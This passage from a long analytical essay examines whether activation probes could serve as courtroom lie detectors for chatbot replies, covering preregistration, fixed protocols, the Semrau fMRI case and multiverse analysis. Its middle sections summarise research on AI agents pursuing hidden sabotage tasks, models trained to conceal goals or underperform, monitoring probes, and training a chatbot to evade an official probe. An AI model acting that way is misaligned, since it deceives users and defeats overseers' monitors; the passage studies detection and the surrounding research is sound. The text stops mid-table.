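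Ravulapalli and Chadha's paper also shows why a plan should specify how much data a conclusion needs. One of their preregistered tests looked for cases where a probe got a program's output right but the model got it wrong. None of the four models showed the expected gap, which triggered the registered rule for abandoning the claim. But the plan also required at least 40 wrong answers, and the models gave only 7 to 12. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore reported that the test was too weak to show that the gap was absent.

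### Arguments over preregistration

Van Miltenburg and colleagues mainly argue that a time-stamped plan lets readers distinguish a test of an earlier hypothesis from a pattern researchers noticed in the data. They add that writing the plan takes little extra work and makes researchers think about their methods. In 2021 they found only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mentioned preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI conferences and journals still do not require it. They want a mandate, though they acknowledge that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects.

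Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, set out the case on both sides as a dialogue. Their objections include the following:

- Researchers reuse the same datasets, so most of them already know something about the data when they register.
- Someone who has publicly predicted a result may become more invested in it and work harder to find it.
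- Stricter checks reduce false discoveries but also true ones, and may push researchers toward safe, predictable questions.

The last two objections matter less in a dispute. An expert can register a probe procedure without predicting its verdict, and doesn't need freedom to discover new hypotheses when judging one sentence. The first objection remains serious, because both sides may have had access to the disputed conversation for months. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration should be limited to research where people can tolerate little risk of error. They name legal decision support as a high-risk application, so even their fairly skeptical position supports considering preregistration for something like the warranty case.

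Vaccaro begins her argument with the cost of experiments. To show how much researchers' choices matter, she tested in 2,430 ways whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates toward it. Depending on the model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people typically show. A researcher could have selected from these results to report consistent anchoring in three different models. If the researcher published only the code for those three, others could reproduce the result without learning about the rest.

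Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because it restores the constraint that cost used to impose. This is convincing for researchers who register before starting. But others could run many cheap experiments before registering, so preregistration only constrains them if something prevents or exposes that earlier search.

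### Measured effects and departures from plans

Nobody seems to have measured whether preregistration makes probe verdicts more accurate. The evidence from other sciences is indirect and comes mostly from comparisons of how often registered and unregistered studies report positive results.

In economics, the benefit of preregistration seems to depend on how detailed it is. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading journals. It found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant). When a registration came with an analysis plan, it found signs of less p-hacking and publication bias.

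The results from psychology conflict. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. Three earlier comparisons found fewer positive results in preregistered work (64 against 79 percent, 48 against 66 percent, and 44 against 96 percent). The last of these looked at registered reports, in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data. The other two included some registered reports, while van den Akker and colleagues excluded them. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from outside review, which would be a reason to have someone other than the expert examine a probe plan. The evidence for this is thin, because *The Meaningfulness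 of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, one of the earlier comparisons, found average effects of 0.18 in registered reports and 0.22 in other preregistered studies, a difference that could easily be chance.

Researchers also often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 38 plans behind articles that had earned a preregistration badge in a leading psychology journal. They excluded 11 because the plan was too hard to identify or lacked basic details. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans fully, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose. In sports science, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found that for 93 of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, the registration contained a different hypothesis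 or none. Results supported the hypothesis in 45 percent of the preregistered papers and 56 percent of those that were not preregistered.

It should be easier to follow a preregistered plan in a probe analysis than in a psychology study. Many of the deviations in psychology concerned sample sizes and the exclusion of participants. For example, one team accidentally recruited 81 children instead of 80. These problems don't arise when an expert runs fixed scripts on fixed files, and another expert can rerun the scripts to check.

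Errors in the plan or the code will still occur, and hiding them is worse than departing from the plan. The registered plan for *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) had a sign error in one formula. The researchers left the plan unchanged and reported the error beside the correct formula. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a study of deception in language models, includes a log of corrections. In one entry, the researchers report that an analysis had matched records from different conditions, and that they reran it and retracted their earlier interpretation.

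A log should also show what the expert knew at the time of each decision. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) separates choices made before any data existed, after seeing other data, and after the result. An expert who changes the plan could report the verdicts under both the original and revised plans. Courts would need to avoid treating every disclosed change as a sign of bad faith. In *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, about 17 percent of those with preregistration experience said that deviating from a plan had reduced a study's credibility.

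### Registering the winner of a private search

The main objection is that anyone with the model's weights and the disputed text can try many probes in private, then register one that gives the verdict they want. The plan would still be precise and correctly time-stamped, and the final run would follow it. In the earlier hypothetical case of 3,600 specifications with a correlation of 0.9, a full search would find at least one specification that flags the reply for 30 percent of honest replies. Registering that specification afterwards would not lower this rate, but the expert could present the result as coming from a preregistered test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

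Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests. She accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Van Miltenburg and colleagues likewise acknowledge that nothing stops someone from filing several plans or registering a study they have already run. Lawyers who hire several experts can also report selectively, by revealing just one of the experts' private plans. Requiring each side to disclose every plan it has filed would help, but it wouldn't cover experts who tried probes and filed nothing.

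**Withholding the disputed text.** Organizers of prediction contests keep the correct answers for the test data secret until the teams have submitted their predictions. The warranty case has no known answer to hide, so a neutral party would have to withhold the conversation instead. But the customer received the chatbot's reply, and the shop probably stored it. The customer's expert may not yet have the shop's instructions, and could be required to file a plan before receiving them. This helps only in part, because the expert could write imitation instructions and search for a specification that flags them. Suppose a specification that flags the imitation has a 40 percent chance of also flagging the original. An expert who found one would then have a 40 percent chance of the wanted verdict, compared with 5 percent for a plan fixed without a search. The shop's expert could search with the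 original instructions.

An independent custodian, such as a neutral laboratory, could hold the registered files, run the probe once and report the result, whatever it was. This would prevent the expert from changing the plan or secretly repeating the run, and it would solve the problem of missing code. It would also prevent a private search beforehand if only the custodian had access to the model. With an open model such as Llama, the expert could finish the search before sending the files. If the shop had fine-tuned an open model and kept the new weights private, the expert could still search using the public version, though the results might not carry over.

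A student in Hofman and colleagues' study suggested automatically recording and time-stamping each step of data preparation and training. For a closed model, the company running it could log every request for activations, and a court could compare the log with the registered plan. That would constrain an outside expert, but if the company were a party to the dispute, someone else would have to keep the log. With an open model, the expert could run analyses on a computer that isn't logged.

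A plan agreed by both sides is the only one of the four remedies that can still work when the model is open and both sides have the full conversation. The customer's expert can search for a specification that gives "false", but the shop's expert has to accept it before the custodian runs it. However, both experts may have searched. If the specifications disagree, the shop's expert can object to every one that gives "false" and the customer's expert to every one that gives "true", always citing some published weakness. To avoid a deadlock, the experts could argue only about how well the specifications perform on new warranty replies that are known to be true or false, and a neutral expert could settle any remaining disagreements. The neutral expert could also draw one specification at random from those that both sides consider sound, so that neither side controls which one is used.

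The custodian could add some protection by generating new training examples after the experts file the plan. If a private search had succeeded only because of an unusual training sample or random seed, its result would probably not replicate with the new examples, but a result that depended on the pooling rule might.

An expert can legitimately explore before registration if they use other material and report the exploration, as in the September pooling experiment. The disputed statement itself has no substitute, so an expert who has already explored on it can't start afresh.

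### A faithful plan can still be a bad one

Hofman and colleagues warn that someone can register a poor measure of success and follow the plan perfectly. In one of their examples, a model was nearly 100 percent accurate at predicting whether a social media post would get at least ten reposts, because very few posts do. When researchers instead predicted the number of reposts, they could explain only about 35 percent of the variance. Registering the first measure in advance would not have made it a better test of how predictable a post's popularity is.

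An expert could make the same mistake by registering the instruction-pair probe because it did well in von Klinski and colleagues' first persona test. That probe did worse than chance when all replies followed the same persona's instructions, which is closer to how a shop's chatbot works, and preregistration would not fix this. Required checks can catch such a weakness only if the plan's writer thinks to include the right ones.

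*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that reading preregistration strictly can lock researchers into a faulty analysis, and that departing from the plan may improve the result. Under a strict registration, von Klinski and colleagues would have had to leave two older probes at very early layers or report moving them as a deviation. Reporting the deviation is better, but readers must then judge whether the reason for it was good, and preregistration was supposed to reduce the need for such judgments.

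The two experts in the warranty case could also each register a defensible plan without having searched at all, with the plans differing only in their training data. Both experts could pass their own checks, follow their plans exactly and reach opposite verdicts, and the court could not tell from the registrations which one to believe.

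## Fixed protocols and the standards courts apply to lie detection

In *United States v. Semrau*, a defense expert tested the defendant twice with a brain scanner, got one unfavorable result, changed the test and tried again. The courts refused to admit the evidence, partly because nobody had established standards for using such a test in real cases. A fixed protocol, meaning one procedure set in advance for every case and every analyst, would help meet that objection. It would also stop two experts from registering different but equally defensible plans.

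### The repeated scan

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, faced charges of defrauding public health insurance programs of about $3 million. He denied intending to defraud them and said the billing codes were confusing. His lawyer approached Steven Laken, whose company, Cephos, sold lie detection using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. The US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) describes what followed.

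Laken and the lawyer wrote the questions together. The prosecution didn't know about the tests, so it couldn't propose questions or observe. On December 30, 2009, Laken scanned Semrau once with questions about billing codes and once with questions about charging separately for a routine test of involuntary movements. He concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive" in the first scan and "being deceptive" in the second. Semrau had complained that the questions were long and hard to read in time, and Laken suspected fatigue. Two weeks later, he repeated the second test in the evening with shorter questions. This time the result was "not deceptive", and Laken reported that Semrau was telling the truth on both subjects.

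Laken's reasons for repeating the test were plausible. According to Matte (2013), *fMRI Lie Detection Validity and Admissibility as Evidence in Court*, he testified that people can become tired enough after about two scans to affect the results. But the questions in the first scan were also long, and Laken questioned and repeated only the test that had gone against Semrau.

Matte, who runs a polygraph company, also reports that Laken admitted to "a huge false positive problem," with the method classifying 60 to 70 percent of truthful people as liars. This makes an unfavorable scan weak evidence of lying and gives an expert a reason to repeat it. Suppose each scan independently clears 35 percent of truthful people and 10 percent of liars. A truthful person is then 3.5 times as likely as a liar to pass a single scan. If an expert can run up to five scans and stop at the first pass, 88 percent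 of truthful people and 41 percent of liars pass, and the ratio falls to 2.2.

Laken also argued that the unfavorable result had only a 6 percent chance of being accurate. The prosecution's statistician, Peter Imrey, testified that this was mathematically wrong. The figure seems to have been the share of truthful people whom the test would clear at Semrau's score, not the chance that the result was accurate. If a test flags every liar and 94 percent of truthful people, and half of those tested are lying, a flagged person has a 52 percent chance of lying. Such a result is almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the person was probably truthful.

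### Why the courts excluded the scans

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Since 2023 the rule has also stated that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards controlling its use, and whether scientists generally accept it.

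The magistrate judge, Tu Pham, accepted that researchers could test fMRI lie detection and had published peer-reviewed studies of it. He found against it on the other factors:

- **Error rates.** Laken and his colleagues had reported accuracy of 86 to 93 percent in the laboratory, but nobody knew the error rate in real cases. Laboratory subjects lied because researchers told them to, usually for a reward of about $50 if they went undetected. Semrau faced prison and was answering questions about events six to eight years earlier. He was also 63, while a key study had tested only people aged 18 to 50.
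- **Standards.** The field had no agreed standards for real cases. Even if Laken's own protocol had been good enough, he appeared to have broken it, because none of the studies he cited had retested a person after a deceptive result. Pham asked whether a fourth scan would have found Semrau deceptive again.
- **Acceptance.** Three of Laken's own collaborators had written in 2008 that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection."

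Pham also recommended exclusion under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude material when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Semrau had risked nothing by taking the tests, since Laken testified that an unfavorable result would never have been released. Laken also couldn't tell whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only whether he had been truthful overall.

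A jury convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud and acquitted him of the rest. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals unanimously upheld both grounds for excluding the scans. According to Matte, the court was particularly troubled that the false-positive problem could justify retesting anyone until they passed. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who had written about the technology, thought the decision was right given what researchers knew at the time.

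Probes avoid some of these problems. A probe can score one particular statement, which Laken's method could not. Fatigue also doesn't affect a saved model, and running the same probe on the same text should give almost exactly the same score. If the verdict changes between runs, the expert has almost certainly changed the specification, so trying a fourth specification is equivalent to running a fourth scan.

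The objection about error rates applies just as strongly to probes. Most published results come from artificial datasets, and an expert who designs a new specification for one case has no record of its past performance. Unlike preregistration, a fixed protocol could solve this problem, because researchers can apply the same procedure to many cases where the truth is known and count its mistakes. To show with 95 percent confidence that the protocol flags fewer than 1 percent of honest replies, they would need to test it on about 300 independent honest replies with no false alarms.

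Pham wrote that with more testing, better standards and wider acceptance, courts might admit fMRI lie detection even without a measured error rate from real cases.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already covers an expert who testifies about a probe. It is less clear what happens if someone offers a probe's output without an expert. For example, a shop employee might print a log from monitoring software that automatically scored the chatbot's replies. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to such evidence, but the proposal has stalled.

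The federal judiciary published a draft rule on "machine-generated" evidence in August 2025. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that public comments were divided over whether the rule was needed yet and whether it should always require an expert. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee recommended no action in May 2026 but revised the draft. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

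In June, the committee's parent body sent the rule back for more study, according to a law firm's summary, Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee then scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence.

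Even if the revised rule took effect, it would not prevent a repeat of *Semrau*. It requires a party to give notice that it intends to offer evidence, so an opponent might not learn about a test before it is run, or about tests whose results the party withheld.

### What a protocol for probes would contain

A protocol would need most of the entries in a preregistered plan, from the exact text to the threshold. *Semrau* suggests several more:

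- **Scope.** The protocol should list the models and kinds of statement on which researchers have tested it. An expert should give no verdict outside that list.
- **Repeats.** It should list the technical faults that justify another run, such as a corrupted file. Someone who has not seen the score should decide whether a fault occurred, and the expert should report every run.
- **Notice.** Both sides should know about the analysis before it happens.
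- **Error rates.** These should be separate for each kind of reply, with the number of replies behind each rate.
- **Conclusion.** The expert should report, for example, that a score exceeds a threshold passed by 1 percent of honest warranty replies. "The chatbot lied" would go beyond that result.
- **Version.** If the protocol changes between the disputed conversation and the trial, a rule should determine which version applies. Otherwise the experts could each choose the version that suits their side.

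For each technical choice, a protocol can fix a value or a rule for finding one. "Read layer 22" is a value, while "read the layer 27.5 percent of the way through" and "read the layer with the best validation score" are rules. Layer 22 and the 27.5 percent rule give the same layer in Llama-3.3-70B but very different layers in a smaller model.

| Entry in the protocol | Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
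|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | Layer 22, 28% of the way through | Layer 22, 69% of the way through |
| 27.5% of the way through | Layer 22 | Layer 9 |
| Best validation score | Depends on the validation data | Depends on the validation data |

Fixing the layer number leaves an expert no choice of layer, but there is little reason to expect layer 22 to serve the same function in two different models. Fixing the layer as a fraction of the model's depth adjusts for the number of layers, but a fraction that works well in one model can still select a bad layer in another. Layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B is one of the layers where Poulis and colleagues' probes, trained on plain sentences, ranked false negated sentences above true ones.

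Choosing the layer by validation score adapts to each model, but the choice can change with the sample, as it did in most of the *HalluTracer* comparisons. Even if the protocol supplied the validation data and a tie-break, small numerical differences between computers could determine which of two nearly equal layers is chosen. Using both approaches would probably be best. The organization that maintains the protocol could apply a validation rule once to each new model and publish the resulting layer, which experts would then have to use.

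### A study with most settings held constant

The October 2026 FIBS study by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows how far one procedure can be reused across models. The researchers kept many settings the same across nine models from three families, although their goal was to detect deceptive AI agents, not to write a protocol for courts.

They trained four types of probe. The simplest fits a logistic regression at each of six layers and averages the results, and the second does the same with small neural networks. Both read only the last token of the reply. The third, called EFC, combines the six layers at each token and uses the average of the resulting features and how they vary together across tokens. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) that compares information across tokens and layers.

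| Choice | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Layers | Fractions of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9 of each model's depth, rounded to the nearest layer |
| Tokens | Final user and assistant turns, or only the last token for the two simpler probes |
| Training settings | Tuned on one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and reused on the others |
| Probe type | All four reported |
| Follow-up question | Different questions for different tests |
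| Earlier reasoning | Removed for Qwen and Nemotron models in the main results, kept for Kimi K3 |
| Threshold for detecting sabotage | Set on the same runs used to measure detection |

Reusing the training settings seems to have reduced performance only slightly. The researchers repeated the full search on two other large models, which gave eight combinations of model and probe type. In seven of them, the reused settings were the best or second best. The exception was the neural network probe on Kimi K3, where the reused settings ranked sixth of 32, with a validation AUROC of 0.917 compared with 0.946 for the best settings.

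In the main tests, agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden task the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On two collections of these tasks, the strongest probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that monitored the agents' actions as text. On Qwen3.5-397B, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the EFC probe's detection rate for steps from the start of the sabotage onward was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a Kimi K3 monitor's.

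The probes also did well on some lies that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models that developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and only 0.63 on the last. A much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to the follow-up question, had about the same median AUROC.

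These results are good evidence that a fixed recipe can work on several large models, but they don't yet provide a protocol that leaves an expert no choices. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, each of the four probe types caught the most sabotage of any probe on at least one of the nine models. The choice of follow-up question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, though by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. Keeping an agent's earlier reasoning lowered every probe's AUROC on the sabotage tasks by 0.13 to 0.17 on Nemotron-3 Nano, even though it had helped on questions about using an answer key.

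An expert also couldn't copy the thresholds for the sabotage tasks, because the researchers set them using steps they knew to be honest from the same test. In the warranty case, a protocol would need a threshold set beforehand using other replies.

### Different lies and new models

Natarajan and colleagues found that different kinds of deception need different probes, so a protocol that requires the same probe for every kind will sometimes require the wrong one. Similarly, Laken's collaborators noted that false confessions and false denials may produce different patterns of activity in brain scans, and suggested that separate uses of the scans might need separate protocols.

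A protocol for probes could likewise specify one probe for claims that contradict the chatbot's instructions and another for flattery. But the experts might then argue over which category a reply belongs to instead of which probe to use. If the customer had said that she hoped the warranty covered water damage, the chatbot's reply could fit either category. The protocol would need a rule for such cases, perhaps that both probes must agree before the expert reports a verdict.

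Each new model would also need its own validation. In the FIBS study, every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, so good results on a large model don't justify using the same procedure on a small one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a test scenario that produces deception in one model may produce quite different behavior in another, so researchers need to check the replies by hand. A shop may replace its model after only a few months, and validation could easily take longer. The shop would then have to keep the old model's weights for any later dispute.

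A fixed protocol also spreads any error it contains to every expert who follows it. If it had copied the original threshold calculation for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, every expert would have used a threshold that did not match the described method. Disagreement between experts can expose such errors, and a required procedure reduces that disagreement. If the protocol is published, a company might also train its chatbot until the official probe stopped flagging false replies, whether or not the replies had become more honest.

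### The shortage of known lies

To measure how often a protocol catches lies, researchers need replies they know to be lies. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three problems with existing examples.

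A deceptive reply may be closer to a reflex than a strategy. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, and have no idea what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the model's behavior changes as it would if the model were following a strategy.

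The second problem is role-play. In one benchmark scenario, a secret service agent has a reason to hide a possible security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply contradicted the facts in the prompt, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novel would. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would likely write prompts like the benchmark's, it often named AI safety researchers. The model may have treated the exercise as fiction.

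Third, a prompt can change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon that identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A researcher who labeled "I am Qwen" a lie in the first case might be wrong.

They also consider five ways around these problems and find each incomplete:

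- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, without asking about its intentions. They would still have to establish what it believes.
- They could use the model's written reasoning to label lies. This would miss any lie that the model doesn't put into words.
- They could train a model to hold a known belief. They would then have to check that the training worked, which raises the original problem again.
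- They could collect apparent lies from ordinary use. These have many possible explanations and are often even harder to label.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones. Without confirmed examples of strategic lies, they couldn't tell whether this had happened.

The warranty case avoids part of this difficulty. The customer alleges only that the model represented its statement as false, so she doesn't have to prove a strategy. Hollinsworth and colleagues make the same simplification by training their probes to detect "knowing falsehoods". In most of their data, they assume that a model believes something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it.

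That assumption would be a serious problem in the warranty case. The shop's instructions clearly excluded water damage, so under the FIBS definition the chatbot's reply would count as a knowing falsehood before anyone ran a probe. But the shop could argue that the chatbot had overlooked the exclusion. A probe trained on these labels might have learned to detect any contradiction with the conversation, including an honest mistake. Its success on lies that don't contradict the conversation is some evidence against this, but it doesn't show how the probe would score a chatbot that had misread its instructions.

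Researchers also have to decide what to conclude when a probe fails. The axial probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on the hidden-goal model, which had learned to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, despite its training, the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behavior. Their explanation may be correct, but if the maintainers of a protocol could remove difficult examples on these grounds after seeing the results, they could make its error rate look lower than it was.

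Honest replies are easier to find than lies, so a protocol's false-alarm rate might be fairly well known while its detection rate is very uncertain. Suppose it flags 1 percent of honest replies and somewhere between 20 and 90 percent of knowing falsehoods. A knowing falsehood is then 20 to 90 times as likely as an honest reply to be flagged, so a flag is strong evidence of lying even at the lower end. But an honest reply is only 1.2 to 9.9 times as likely as a knowing falsehood to go unflagged, so the absence of a flag may be weak evidence of honesty. The shortage of known lies would therefore weaken a verdict in the shop's favor more than one in the customer's.

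If the dispute is over whether the chatbot lied or made a mistake, the false-alarm rate in this calculation should come from honest mistakes, not true statements. Researchers could create such mistakes by writing instructions that wrongly say the warranty covers water damage, so that the chatbot's reply is false but agrees with everything it was told. Cases in which a chatbot had the correct terms but overlooked them are much harder to collect, because nobody can label one without first establishing what the model represented.

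### Who would write the protocol

Laken founded the company that sold the test, held a patent on one version of it and covered the costs of testing Semrau. He acknowledged that he and the company could benefit financially if courts began to admit such evidence. A company that sells probes would have the same conflict of interest if it wrote the protocol for using them.

AI developers know their models best and have access to closed ones, but they or their customers will often be defendants, so they would have reason to prefer a high threshold, a narrow scope and long validation periods. Lawyers for consumers would have reason to prefer the opposite. Academic researchers may have no stake in a particular case, but they can favor methods they invented. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which produced *Did you lie?*, has technical expertise and doesn't sell probes. But it may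 depend on developers for access to their models, and a government could itself be a party to a dispute.

Dividing the work could limit these conflicts. Technical researchers could measure how many honest replies and lies each threshold flags, using test replies that neither developers nor probe companies had seen. Courts or legislators could then decide how many false accusations to accept, because that is a question of fairness between the parties. Judges are unlikely to settle the technical details quickly, given the slow progress of Rule 707.

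Judges may also consider whether an expert's opinion grew out of independent research or was developed for testimony, as the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee noted. A protocol published before a dispute begins would have an advantage on this point, whoever wrote it. But it would still be one defensible specification among many, and a court that received only its verdict could not tell whether most of the others would have produced the same one.

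## Multiverse analysis of a probe finding

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible specification on the disputed statement and reports all the verdicts. Preregistration and fixed protocols each commit the expert to one specification, and Bell and Kampman point out that a choice made in advance still leaves the others untested. A multiverse analysis also handles private searches better than preregistration, because it doesn't matter which probes an expert has already tried. If the customer's expert has secretly found one probe that flags "The warranty covers water damage", the results will show that probe next to the ones that don't. The difficulty is deciding which specifications to include and how to count them.

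### How the method works

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalyzed a paper on whether women's religiosity and political attitudes change with fertility over the menstrual cycle. The paper had reported that on fertile days, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. To analyze the raw answers, the original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate when the next period would start, whom to count as single and whom to exclude.

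Steegen and colleagues listed the reasonable alternatives for each decision, taking them where possible from other papers by the original researchers. After they removed combinations of choices that contradicted each other, 120 versions of the first study's data remained and 210 of the second's. They then ran the original statistical test on every version. The original paper had reported a significant effect on religiosity in the first study, but only 7 of the 120 versions produced one. In the second study, 88 of the 210 did.

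The analysis also showed that some of the disagreement came from one answer option in the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. For social attitudes, the effect was nearly always significant if these women counted as single and not significant if they counted as being in relationships. A clearer question would have removed the choice. Steegen and colleagues call removing choices in this way deflating the multiverse, and it applies to probes too. If most of the disagreement about a statement came from the pooling rule, research on which tokens carry the signal would help more than another comparison of layers.

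*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015; revised journal version 2020) introduced a similar method that adds a statistical test. The researcher lists all specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another, then plots their results from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. The researcher then tests whether the whole set of results could have arisen by chance.

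Their main example is a study reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, of which 37 gave a significant result. To find out how many to expect by chance, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran all the specifications each time. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles, so the original data gave no sign of a real effect. The method can also support a finding. In data from an experiment with fictitious job applications, 85 of 90 specifications showed significantly fewer callbacks for applicants with distinctively Black names, which almost never happened after shuffling.

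Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, applied the idea to a dispute over which of two common methods of training neural networks, Adam or stochastic gradient descent, produces more accurate image classifiers. They found that the answer depended almost entirely on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They ran a sample of the possible combinations of settings, fitted a statistical model to predict the rest, and used the model's uncertainty to decide which settings to try next. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) plotted 960 combinations of choices in a study that used machine learning for social science.

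Multiverse analysis suits probes because running the disputed conversation through the model once provides the activations for many specifications. Researchers may not need to test every specification in a large grid. If 70 percent of a random sample of 200 specifications gave "false", the standard error of that share would be about 3 percentage points.

### Flip rate and modal share

Two numbers summarize how far the specifications agree. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different verdicts:

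*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of specifications, *n* is the number that give a particular verdict, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. The modal share is the fraction of specifications that give the most common verdict.

Suppose the experts in the warranty case run 100 specifications. Seventy give "false", 20 give "true" and 10 are undecided. Then

*F* = 1 − (70 × 69 + 20 × 19 + 10 × 9) / (100 × 99) = 0.46

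and the modal share is 0.70. Half of the specifications average over the reply and half read its final token. The table separates the two.

| Pooling rule | False | True | Undecided | Flip rate | Modal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Averaging | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Final token | 22 | 18 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Among the specifications that use averaging, 96 percent agree, while disagreement among those that use only the final token is close to the maximum possible with three verdicts, about 0.67. How solid the finding looks therefore depends on which pooling rule an expert reports, even if they varied everything else.

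*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson et al., 2026) measures the influence of a choice by comparing specifications that are identical except for that choice. If each averaging specification in the example has a counterpart that reads the final token, there are 50 such pairs. At least 26 of them must have different verdicts, because 48 averaging specifications give "false" and only 22 final-token ones do. The method can also report the worst case instead of the average, which would reveal a choice that usually has no effect but has a large one in a few combinations.

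Neither the flip rate nor the modal share reflects how close the scores are to the threshold. A statement whose scores all lie close to the threshold, some above and some below, can have the same flip rate as one with extreme scores in both directions. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) proposes a measure of how much similarly accurate models' scores vary for a single case. A simpler option is to publish the scores with the verdicts.

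### Mahale's study of circuits

The closest measurement of these quantities was made on circuits rather than probes. A circuit is a part of a model's network that is supposed to explain how the model performs a task. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether companies could rely on circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Such documentation is of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would have written something incompatible with it.

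The study had GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score each connection's importance, how to disable parts of the network, how to measure a circuit's performance and how large a circuit to keep. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behavior depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components.

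Mahale preregistered 18,480 specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840, and 7,561 of those produced a claim. The flip rate among them was 73.2 percent. The most common claim, at 41.1 percent, attributed the behavior to many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5 percent, contradicted it by attributing the same model's behavior on the same task to a few components, mostly in late layers.

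Mahale then checked how much disagreement would remain if everybody made one of the choices in the same way.

| What is held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
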